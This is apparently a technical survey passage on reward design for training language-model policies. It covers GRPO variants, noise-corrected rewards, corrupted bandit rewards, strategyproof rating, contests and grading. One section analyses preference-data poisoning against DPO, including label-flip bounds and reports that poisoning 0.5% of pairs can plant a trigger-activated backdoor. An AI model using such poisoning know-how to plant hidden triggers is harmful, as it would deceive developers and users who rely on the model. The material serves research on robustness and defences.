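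Two policies were trained with GRPO and with MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The benchmarks measure factual accuracy (FACTS), win rate against the untrained policy (AlpacaEval) and instruction following (IFEval). The ODRPO rows use the Gini-Med weights.

| Policy and method | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0% | 56.9% | 64.8% |
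| Qwen2.5-7B, ODRPO with GRPO | 20.0% | 58.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2% | 53.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODRPO with MaxRL | 16.3% | 57.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2% | 55.3% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, ODRPO with GRPO | 13.0% | 56.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ODRPO with MaxRL | 13.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |

ODRPO improved 10 of the 12 results, with no measurable increase in training time. Most of the gains are small, and Patel and colleagues report no error bars. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The weights may not matter much. With GRPO and Qwen2.5-7B, the average score across the three benchmarks was 47.8% without weights, 47.5% with Gini weights and 48.1% with Gini-Med weights.

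An alternative is to ask the rater several times. Patel and colleagues tried this with MaxRL, using the most common of 8, 16 or 32 scores for each response. The best AlpacaEval result was 54.6%, with 16 scores, while ODRPO with Gini-Med weights reached 57.2% with a single score per response. But plain GRPO also reached 56.9% with a single score, so much of the difference is explained by MaxRL being a weak baseline. Using the most common score also discards information that an average would keep, and they didn't test averages.

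### Adding noise and removing it

ReDit adds noise to break ties, while reward clustering creates ties so that small score differences don't affect the policy. The two are compatible because ReDit's noise is independent for each response, but a reward model's small score differences often follow a pattern.

Suppose all eight responses in each group are equally good, and four of them are long. If a reward model adds 0.02 to the score of every long response, GRPO gives the long ones an advantage of 1 and the short ones −1 in every group. Random noise also produces advantages of about the same size, but it favours long responses in some groups and short ones in others. After 100 groups, the average advantage of long responses is still 1 with the biased scores, but typically within 0.04 of zero with noise. The policy therefore learns to write long answers from the biased scores, while noise mostly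 moves it in no consistent direction.

Adding noise therefore suits rewards that are accurate but have few levels, such as automatic checks of mathematical answers, when the responses in many groups tie. Merging scores suits continuous rewards when many responses are equally good and the small gaps between their scores reflect the reward model's biases. ReDit's failure to help with continuous scores is consistent with this. If the small gaps reflect real differences in quality, neither method is suitable, because noise obscures them and merging removes them.

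The hardest case is a group in which every response fails. Noise changes the policy, but in no useful direction, and merging leaves it unchanged. Partial credit can do better if it reflects real progress, as it did in *Coverage, Not Targeting*.

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Viswanathan and colleagues, who developed reward clustering, compare noise with clustering on the same policy and prompts, or test the two together. Combining them would replace a reward model's small biased differences with random ones. A useful experiment would compare noise, clustering, dynamic sampling, and GRPO without the division, with several runs of each. It would also report results separately for groups where every response passes and groups where every response fails, because a method that helps the policy explore after failure might only disturb it after success.

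## Noisy, corrupted and strategic ratings

A rating can be wrong because of chance, an attacker, or a strategic rater who wants a particular result. Chance errors, such as careless clicks, partly cancel out over many ratings. An attacker's false ratings all err in the same direction, and a strategic rater exaggerates in whichever direction helps. The effects of a bounded range and a coarser scale depend on which kind of error is present.

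### Correcting for chance

Suppose an automatic checker passes a wrong response with probability $\rho^+$ (the false-positive rate) and fails a correct one with probability $\rho^-$ (the false-negative rate). If the true reward $r$ is 0 or 1, the observed reward $\tilde r$ has the average

$$E[\tilde r] = \rho^+(1-r) + (1-\rho^-)\,r = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r$$

Solving for $r$ suggests the corrected reward

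$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

which equals the true reward on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, take this correction from research on mislabelled training data and apply it to policy training.

When the checker's false positive and false negative rates are both 0.2, the correction changes an observed reward of 0 to −0.33 and an observed reward of 1 to 1.33. A correct response gets 1.33 in 80% of cases and −0.33 in the rest, which averages to 1. Removing the bias therefore widens the range, and the corrected rewards become noisier as the checker gets worse.

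| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Corrected values | Width of range | Standard deviation for a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.14 and 1.29 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.33 and 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −1.00 and 2.33 | 3.33 | 1.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −4.00 and 6.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

If the two rates add up to 1, the checker passes correct and wrong responses equally often, and no correction can help. Clipping the corrected rewards to between 0 and 1 turns them back into exactly the uncorrected rewards, with the same bias.

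### Training on corrected rewards

Standard GRPO cancels the correction because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide the corrected rewards by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation. To get this estimate, they subtract the variance due to flips from the variance of the corrected rewards. For a policy that solves half its attempts, with both error rates at 0.2, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.69. Flips contribute 0.44, which leaves the true variance of 0.25. With only five responses per prompt, as in their experiments, the variance estimate is rough and can even be negative, so they set a minimum.

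To estimate the error rates, they hold out 20% of the training problems and spoil half the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code. They count how often the reward model passes spoiled answers and fails correct ones. For GSM8K, this gives 747 answers of each kind, enough to estimate the factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ to within about 18% to 24% for the two reward models they used. The policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers. If so, the measured false-positive rate will be too low.

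The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training without GRPO's division, first with deliberately flipped rewards and then with two public reward models.

| Source of rewards | $\rho^+$ | $\rho^-$ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama 3.2 1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 0 | 0 | 74.3% | | 65.7% | |
| Flipped | 0.1 | 0.2 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
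| Flipped | 0.2 | 0.3 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| Flipped | 0.4 | 0.5 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| RLHFlow reward model | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 74.9% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath reward model | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The correction helped in every row, but it's not clear that removing bias was the reason. Without the division, subtracting the group's mean already removes $\rho^+$, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by a constant, $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$. With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, this doubles the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as halving β would. Llama did better with flipped and corrected rewards than with true ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularisation, but the weaker relative penalty could also explain this result. A fair comparison would include uncorrected training with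 a smaller β.

The evidence is weaker for the version that includes GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the RLHFlow reward model, the full correction raised Qwen's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1%, while correcting the rewards but not the standard deviation lowered it to 72.8%. By the paper's argument, this partial correction should leave the advantages unchanged, so the 3.7-point drop probably reflects variation between runs. That drop is larger than the 2.6-point gain from the full correction.

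El Mansouri and colleagues converted the reward models' continuous scores into passes and failures at a threshold of zero. This threshold seems too strict, since with it AceMath rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted only 2% of wrong ones. A lower threshold would accept more correct and more wrong answers, and might raise the total information. Zero is also an arbitrary threshold if these are Bradley-Terry scores.

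The correction also assumes that chance alone determines which wrong responses pass. El Mansouri and colleagues note that a language-model judge may accept a wrong solution because it contains a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step." If such phrases caused all the false positives, a wrong answer containing one would always pass, and the correction would raise its reward from 1 to 1.33. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses part of this problem by estimating a separate flip probability for each comparison from features such as length, but this can work only for features the developer included.

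### How far an attacker can move an average

When $n$ people rate a response on a scale of width $R$, changing one rating moves the mean by at most $R/n$, and changing $k$ ratings moves it by at most $kR/n$. On a scale from 0 to 10 with 100 raters, one false rating moves the mean by at most 0.1. On an unbounded scale, it could move the mean by any amount.

This protection depends on how far apart honest raters score the competing responses. Suppose 100 people each rate responses A and B. Honest raters give A a 7 and B a 6, while attackers give A a 0 and B a 10. Each honest rater adds 1 point to A's lead and each attacker subtracts 10, so ten attackers are enough to put B ahead. If honest raters preferred A by only 0.1 points on average, a single attacker would be enough.

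A pass/fail scale can make the attack much harder or much easier.

| Scale | Honest result | Attackers needed to put B ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | A leads by 1 point | 10 |
| Pass at 6.5 or above | A passes, B fails | 51 |
| Pass at 5 or above | Both pass | 1 |

With the cut at 6.5, an attacker's vote counts as much as an honest one, so B needs a majority. With the cut at 5, honest raters don't distinguish between the two responses, so the one attacker decides the result. A coarser scale limits exaggeration, but it also removes any honest lead that doesn't cross the threshold.

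### Corrupted rewards in bandits

An attacker can do more damage to a learner that acts on early results. A few false rewards may cause a bandit algorithm to permanently stop pulling the best arm, so a small amount of corruption can lead to a large loss.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents an algorithm that limits this damage. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change them after seeing the learner's past choices but not its current one. The total corruption C is the sum of each round's largest change to any arm's reward. Because no reward can change by more than 1, C can't exceed the number of rounds attacked.

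Their algorithm works in phases of increasing length. In each phase it pulls seemingly good arms more often, but it never drops an arm entirely, and it relies only on rewards from the phase just before. False rewards from early on therefore lose their influence. With K arms, where arm $i$ is worse than the best by $\Delta_i$, the regret is at most of order

$$KC + \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm doesn't need to know C. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), which introduced the problem, the corresponding guarantee multiplies the two terms. With ten arms, nine of them worse by 0.1, and a total corruption of 50, the sum is 590 and the product is 45,000. These figures leave out constants, which are large in the newer algorithm.

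An attacker can hide a gap of Δ between two arms for T rounds with a total corruption of about ΔT. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 5,000 for a gap of 0.5 but only 100 for a gap of 0.01. With the smaller gap, the learner also loses at most 100 by choosing the worse arm. An attack that needs little corruption therefore causes little regret, though it may matter a great deal to an attacker who wants that particular arm to win.

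The guarantee holds only if false rewards are bounded. *CRIMED* (2023) studies random corruption of unlimited size, which makes an ordinary average unsafe to use. Lau and Scarlett's threshold questions would reduce the problem, because a false reward of a million gives the same answer as one just above the threshold. However, their guarantees cover only uncorrupted answers.

### Poisoned preference data

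Training on comparisons limits the effect of a single false label in a similar way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO, which needs no reward model. They use a simplified policy that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Let $v$ be the difference between the two responses' features and $z$ the policy's current margin in favour of the preferred one. The gradient of the loss for this pair, before and after someone flips its label, is

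$$-\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$$

Flipping one label changes the gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the policy has learned so far. The feature vectors have a length of at most 1, so the size of this change is at most $2\beta$. To make training end at a chosen target policy, an attacker must therefore flip at least $\lVert g\rVert/(2\beta)$ labels, where $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at that target.

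A target close to the policy that clean data would produce usually has a small $g$, so fewer flips may be enough. Even then, the attack can fail if the dataset lacks comparisons whose flips add up to the right change. Another kind of attack adds false comparisons, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses such additions but leaves open whether its results extend beyond linear models.

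Experiments with language models show that targeted corruption can do harm with far less altered data than broad corruption. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate against a policy trained on clean labels to 45.9%, where 50% would mean no loss. Flipping 30% lowered it to 34.5%. *SAFER* (2025), summarising earlier attacks, reports that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave harmfully. Other attacks succeeded by flipping 0.3% of the labels.

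The $R/n$ limit helps explain this difference if $n$ counts only the ratings relevant to the behaviour in question. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 500 poisoned ones barely affect the average. But if all 500 contain a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, the attacker has supplied all the evidence about how to respond to that phrase.

One defence is to discard the comparisons that would do the most damage if someone had flipped them. The same three researchers develop it in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). A pair's possible influence depends only on how much its two responses differ, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. If $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are the influences of N pairs, K flips can change the average gradient of ordinary DPO by at most

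$$\frac{s_1+\dots+s_K}{N}$$

After the K most influential pairs are gone, the paper's explicit bound on the distance from clean training is

$$\frac{s_1+\dots+s_K + K s_{K+1}}{N} + \frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

This bound is never smaller than the one without a defence, because discarding pairs also loses honest information. The theorem therefore doesn't show that trimming is better, and Yang and colleagues say that it doesn't rank methods. Trimming is worthwhile if the policy would have learned much the same from the discarded pairs as from the remaining ones. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the attack concentrated on influential pairs. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the influential ones less weight.

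### Raters who want a particular result

An interested rater may misreport their opinion to bring the result closer to it. Suppose five people honestly rate a response 6, 6, 6, 6 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean is 5.6. If the last rater reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4.8, closer to the 4 they want. Reporting −4 would bring it to exactly 4, but the scale stops at 0.

The other four can each respond with a 7.5, which brings the mean back to 6. If the scale stopped at 7, they could raise the mean only to 5.6. In both cases, none of the five ratings is honest, so they would be poor training data for a reward model.

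The median stays at 6 whether the last rater reports 4 or 0. A rater whose honest rating is below the median can change the median only by reporting a number above it, which moves the result further from what they want. The reverse holds for a rater whose honest rating is above the median. Honest reporting is therefore always a best choice, a property called strategyproofness. This assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has a favourite result and likes others less the further they lie from it in either direction.

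Hervé Moulin proved a more general result in 1980. Suppose preferences are single-peaked, and a rule uses only the raters' reported favourites and treats all raters alike. The rule is then strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the reports and a set of values fixed in advance. A designer can choose the fixed values to favour high or low results. The mean isn't one of these rules, so it isn't strategyproof.

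The median's protection has drawbacks. A median needs about 1.57 times as many ratings as a mean to be equally precise when honest ratings follow a bell curve. With five whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, the median can take 11 values and the mean 51, so the median produces more ties between responses. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority objects, so ratings of 6, 6, 6, 0 and 0 have the same median as five 6s.

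The median does not always limit an attacker better than the mean does. If honest ratings are 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, changing one 10 to 0 moves the median from 10 to 0 but the mean only from 6 to 4. A rater who honestly favours 10 has no reason to do this, but an attacker might.

### Strategic labels in reward learning

A pass/fail form stops the last rater in the example from exaggerating. If the cutoff is 5, that person's honest rating of 4 already counts as a "fail", and they can't vote any lower. One-bit labels give much less protection when a developer combines comparisons among three or more responses.

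*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when raters judge by criteria the data doesn't record, standard preference learning in effect uses the Borda count, which gives a response one point each time a rater ranks another response below it. Suppose three raters rank the responses B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B then has 8 points and A has 7. If the two who prefer A falsely rank B last, B drops to 6 and A wins, even though each comparison records only one bit.

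Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues show how this can happen in policy training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In one example, one labeller values only clarity and another values only warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, and response B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth, their reports about warmth cancel out, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeller's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

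In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit for $k$ labellers. With five labellers, that is 20%. The proof uses a classic theorem on voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. The bound is for the worst case over all possible preferences, so the loss with five labellers need not be 80% in practice.

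To do better, they restrict the problem. Their method estimates each labeller's reward function separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. They assume that the policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which fails if, for example, a more thorough answer has to be longer. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each labeller, a labeller can gain at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, and the policy falls short of the best one by at most on the order of

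$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. The first term comes from using a median in place of a mean. Having four times as many labellers halves it, but each labeller must then provide 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. The factor $k$ remains even if all labellers agree, when simply pooling their data would reduce the error. These are upper limits, and the paper has no experiments that measure the loss in practice.

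Developers could instead pay raters for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so the developer doesn't need to know the truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Payment would also have to outweigh whatever the rater gains from a biased policy.

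Neither honest reporting nor a median helps if most raters make the same mistake. If three of five raters give a flattering but wrong answer a 9, its median rating is 9. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a learner facing such shared biases must work out which raters to trust.

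## Bounded rewards with several agents

A designer steering a single learner only has to predict what that learner will do. With several agents, the best choice for one can depend on what the others do, so the designer has to predict an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. The reward can also depend on an agent's rank, as in a contest, where one agent's success lowers another's reward. In Rayo and Becker's theory, by contrast, peers only provide information about shared luck.

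### Rounded payoffs in games

*Learning in Games with Quantized Payoff Observations* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and Bambos, 2022) studies players who repeat a game and see only rounded payoffs. Each player keeps a running payoff total for every action and chooses actions with higher totals more often.

In one game, two players each choose left or right, and both receive 100.9 if their choices differ and 99.1 if they match. Suppose the first player chooses left 80% of the time and the second chooses right 80% of the time. For the first player, left is worth 100.54 on average and right 99.46. If the players see these averages rounded to the nearest whole number, 101 and 99, they soon always choose different options. If the averages are rounded to the nearest even number, both options appear to be worth 100, and neither player changes how often they choose each one.

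Lotidis and colleagues prove that this change is abrupt. Below a threshold that depends only on the game, players who start close enough to a strict equilibrium (one where any player who deviates does worse) reach it with high probability, and as fast as with exact payoffs, apart from a constant factor. Above the threshold, they may learn nothing. In continuous optimisation, by contrast, coarser rounding makes the result gradually worse. The difference arises because the right action at a strict equilibrium is better by a fixed amount, so small rounding errors don't change which action looks best.

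The starting point also affects whether rounding removes the difference. If the players in the example start at 60% instead of 80%, the averages are 100.18 and 99.82, and even rounding to the nearest whole number makes both 100.

The order of rounding and averaging also matters. In a second game, the payoffs are 0.8 for different choices and 0.04 for matching ones. If one player picks an option 60% of the time, the other player's average payoff is 0.496 for choosing the other option and 0.344 for choosing the same one. Both averages round to 0. Rounding each payoff before averaging gives 1 and 0, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4, so the players learn. In that case, the other player's random choices work like dithering.

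### Prizes for finishing first

In *Large tournament games* (Bayraktar, Cvitanić and Zhang, 2018), players race to complete a project, as firms once raced to build a good search engine. Progress depends on effort and luck, and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. The main results assume that players are identical, risk-neutral and too numerous for any one to affect the rest, and that the prize budget is fixed.

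Let $H(r)$ be the reward for rank $r$, where 0 is first and 1 is last, and let $\lambda = 2c\sigma^2$, where $c$ is the cost of effort and $\sigma$ the size of luck. Let $F_0(t)$ be the probability that a player who makes no effort finishes by time $t$. Without a deadline, the time $T_\alpha$ by which a share $\alpha$ of the players finish satisfies

$$F_0(T_\alpha) = \frac{\int_0^\alpha e^{-H(r)/\lambda}\,dr}{\int_0^1 e^{-H(r)/\lambda}\,dr}$$

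A smaller fraction means an earlier time. Because the exponential is convex, dividing a given sum equally among the first $\alpha$ of the finishers minimizes the numerator. Paying later finishers more than the minimum would increase the fraction. The fastest reward therefore pays the same bonus to everyone in the first $\alpha$ and the minimum to everyone else. A larger prize for the first finisher would take money from the players competing for the last place that earns a bonus.

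The table compares four rewards that cost 1 per player on average, when $\lambda$ is 1 and the minimum reward is 0.

| Reward | Median finishing time | Average reward minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| Falling evenly from 2 for the first to 0 for the last | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 2 for the first half, 0 for the rest | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 10 for the first tenth, 0 for the rest | 1.71 | 0.11 |

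With the last reward, players race hard until the prizes are gone and then stop trying. The median player finishes mostly by luck.

Two levels are best for the players' own welfare, shown in the last column, only when there is a deadline. Without one, everyone finishes eventually, so effort only changes who gets which share of a fixed sum. The best reward therefore pays everyone the same, and nobody makes any effort. With a deadline, players who miss it get only the minimum, so effort can increase the number who receive a prize. The best cutoff is then the highest completion rate the budget can achieve. For a deadline of 0.41 in the example, paying 2 to the first half gives an average welfare of 0.57. Paying 1 to everybody who finishes in time gives 0.19, because 27% finish and most of the budget goes unspent.

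A designer who wants profit needs more bonus levels. Suppose a project is worth 9 to the designer if finished in month 1, 7 in month 3 and 6 in month 4. If month 4 is the best deadline for bonuses, the optimal bonuses are 3, 1 and 0, so finishing earlier is worth as much to the player as to the designer. A flat bonus would give players no reason to finish in month 1 instead of month 3. Bayraktar and colleagues prove this result only for contests in which players can finish at any time.

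The finding that a two-level reward scheme gets projects finished fastest also depends on gradual progress. In a related model by Nutz and Zhang, where each project succeeds through a single breakthrough, the fastest scheme still gives different rewards to different top ranks.

Unlike the single step in Rayo and Becker's theory, these two levels don't come from limits on the scale. Individual prizes have no upper limit, but their total does, so higher prizes for some mean fewer or smaller prizes for others.

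### Prizes for the best result

Bayraktar and Zhang (2020), in *Terminal Ranking Games*, rank players by how far their projects have advanced at a fixed time $T$. If the designer wants the best possible result at a chosen rank, such as the median, two levels are again optimal. If the designer wants the most total effort, the best reward has no upper or lower limit:

$$R(r) = K + 2\sigma\sqrt{c\,(K-V_0)}\;\Phi^{-1}(r)$$

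Here $r$ is the share of players who did no better, $K$ is the average reward, and $V_0$ is the lowest net benefit that players will accept. The inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the normal distribution function $\Phi$ goes to infinity as $r$ approaches 1 and to minus infinity as $r$ approaches 0.

The cost of effort rises with its square, so a steady pace produces the most effort for a given total cost. Players will keep a steady pace only if a further step is always worth the same, whether they are far ahead or far behind. The reward must therefore rise linearly with the final result. Final results follow a bell curve, which has no limits, so the reward has no limits either.

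If $K$, $c$, $\sigma$ and $T$ are 1 and $V_0$ is 0, the median player receives 1, a player at the 99th percentile receives 5.7, and one at the 1st percentile receives $-3.7$. Under any bounded reward, players with a huge lead slack off and those hopelessly behind give up.

However, few players reach the extremes, so a wide enough cap reduces effort only slightly. Bayraktar and Zhang cap the reward at results of $M$ and $-M$ and prove that the loss of effort shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-M/s}$, where $s = \sigma^2\sqrt{cT/(K-V_0)}$. For players who start at 0 in the example, their capped reward gives the following results.

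| Cap at results of | Highest minus lowest reward | Share of maximum effort | Share of budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 4 | 62% | 44% |
| ±2 | 8 | 89% | 82% |
| ±3 | 12 | 98% | 97% |
| ±4 | 16 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The narrower caps leave money unspent, so a designer could probably get more effort from the same range with a steeper reward.

More effort doesn't benefit the players. Bayraktar and Zhang prove that when rewards are bounded, depend only on rank, and have a fixed total, making them more unequal never improves the players' average net benefit. In the unbounded optimum, the cost of effort uses up everything above $V_0$.

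### Grades and status

Ranking can also fail to motivate when players have unequal abilities. In *Grading Exams* (2009), Dubey and Geanakoplos consider students who care about their class rank and whose scores depend on effort and luck. They find coarse grades such as A, B and C often motivate these students better than exact scores. If abilities differ widely, the best grading scheme with fixed score boundaries is always coarse.

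Suppose two students each value ranking above the other at 1, a tie at 0 and ranking below at −1. All scores within the following ranges are equally likely.

| Student | If the student works | If the student doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 85 to 95 | 75 to 85 |
| Weaker | 65 to 75 | 55 to 65 |

With exact scores, the stronger student always ranks first, so neither has a reason to work. The teacher could instead report only an A for 90 or above, a B for scores from 70 up to 90 and a C for anything lower. If both work, the stronger student gets an A half the time and a B otherwise, while the weaker one gets a B half the time and a C otherwise. They tie in a quarter of cases, so their average payoffs are 0.75 and −0.75.

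If the stronger student stops working, they always get a B and tie half the time, so their payoff falls to 0.5. If the weaker student stops, they always get a C and their payoff falls to −1. Each therefore gains 0.25 by working when the other does, and both will work if the effort itself subtracts less than that from their payoff.

The grade boundaries have to be in the right places. A single pass mark at 50 would remove the incentive again, because both students would always pass. With the boundaries in the example, even the stronger student can't be sure of an A. Dubey and Geanakoplos similarly find that, when abilities differ widely, the best scheme awards fewer A's than there are top students.

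They also prove that if scores are independent, fixed grade boundaries motivate students better than grading on a curve. With two students, a curve that gives an A to the higher score and a B to the lower one has the same weakness as exact scores. An agent rewarded only for beating a much weaker opponent has the same problem, since it wins whether or not it improves.

Coarse grades can also affect who agrees to be graded. Marginal Revolution's *When is coarse grading better?* (2018) quotes a summary of work by Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen, who show that coarse certificates can give the public more information by encouraging middling candidates to apply.

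For example, suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, a certificate costs 45, and buyers pay the average quality they expect. If certificates show exact quality, only sellers above 90 apply. A seller at 90 earns 90 − 45 = 45 with a certificate and the same without one, because the average quality of sellers below 90 is 45. With a pass mark of 50, sellers who pass get 75 and the others get 25. The difference of 50 exceeds the cost, so everyone above 50 applies. The variance in quality that remains after buyers see the certificates is about 208 with the pass mark and 608 with exact certificates. If a certificate costs 20, everyone above 40 applies for an exact one, and exact certificates are more informative than the pass mark.

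### Leaving the follower a margin

Many reward-design problems have a leader, who sets the reward, and a follower, who responds to it. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Wu, Ma and colleagues analyse a leader who can add a limited amount to the follower's existing reward. In their main example, from computer security, a defender places decoys to lure an attacker away from real targets.

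In a small grid world, the follower can walk to a goal worth 3 or to another worth 2. The leader gets a payoff of 1 if the follower passes a certain square on the way to the second goal, and 0 otherwise. The leader can add up to 1 unit of reward at that square. If it adds the full unit, both routes are worth 3, and the leader's payoff depends on how the follower breaks the tie. If it adds less, the follower goes to the first goal.

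Standard methods assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so they can return a reward that only just makes the desired behaviour optimal. Even a tiny error in the leader's model of the follower can then completely change the outcome.

A larger budget would solve the problem. With 1.5 units on the square, the desired route is worth 3.5 and the other is worth 3. The added reward could then be 0.5 lower before the routes tied. Wu and colleagues call this distance the margin, and they call a reward with a positive margin an interior point. If the follower misperceives the added rewards by less than the margin in total, the leader still gets the best possible payoff.

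The follower may still have several equally good routes, as long as they are also equally good for the leader. A robust solution is guaranteed to exist if the leader could achieve the best payoff without spending the whole budget when ties are broken in the leader's favour. If the highest permitted reward is only just enough, as in the original example, the leader has no safe choice.

Followers may also choose poorly. One model assumes that the follower maximises its reward plus $\tau$ times the randomness (entropy) of its choices, so a larger $\tau$ means more mistakes. If the leader's reward is an interior point, the leader's payoff is at least

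$$\left(1 - \frac{2\tau\log|A|}{b\,(1-\gamma)}\right) \times \text{the payoff from a perfectly rational follower}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $b$ is the gap between the follower's best and second-best payoffs from deterministic policies. With five actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.005$ and $b = 0.5$, the leader gets at least 68% of the ideal payoff. Doubling $b$ to 1 raises this minimum to 84%, but the bound gives no guarantee when $b$ is close to zero.

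Scaling up all the rewards would make a given $\tau$ matter less, as it would with a KL penalty. A limited range prevents this, so the leader must create the gap by choosing where to place the reward.

### Agents with different reward scales

Agents of different sizes may need different ranges of reward. *A Rank-Based Reward between a Principal and a Field of Agents* (Alasseur, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2022) designs bonuses for households that save electricity. Ranking all households together by consumption would favour small ones regardless of effort, so the paper groups similar households and ranks each household only within its group.

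The bonus for a given rank is also proportional to the group's usual consumption. If the rate for some rank is €0.01 per kilowatt-hour, a household at that rank gets €20 if its group normally uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours and €100 if its group normally uses 10,000. The rate for each rank is thus the same in all groups, but the range of bonuses differs. In calculations with realistic data for the French market, such bonuses achieved the savings the regulator requires.

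Differences in scale can also arise when every agent receives the same reward. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of language models with different roles, such as searching and answering. Each attempt gets one reward for the whole team, and ordinary GRPO standardises it using the mean and standard deviation over all attempts. But some agents take part in only some attempts, whose rewards may be unusually high or low.

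Suppose a team succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, and an agent that repairs mistakes takes part in only two, one a success and the other a failure. The overall mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the repair agent's advantages are 0.33 and −3. Training mostly discourages what it did, although it may only have received the hardest cases. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's update is roughly proportional to

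$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are those over the steps in which agent $k$ took part. For the repair agent, this is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6.

Their remedy standardises each agent's rewards with its own mean and standard deviation, which brings the factor down to 1. The repair agent's advantages become 1 and −1. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the remedy raised the average score over 16 attempts by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, and largely eliminated sudden spikes in update size. The raw rewards were the same under both methods, so the gains came from the rescaling, not from a wider range or more levels.

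Separate scales can also remove a signal. If both of the repair agent's attempts had failed, the standard deviation of its own rewards would be zero and it would learn nothing from either attempt, whereas training with the shared scale would discourage what it did in both.
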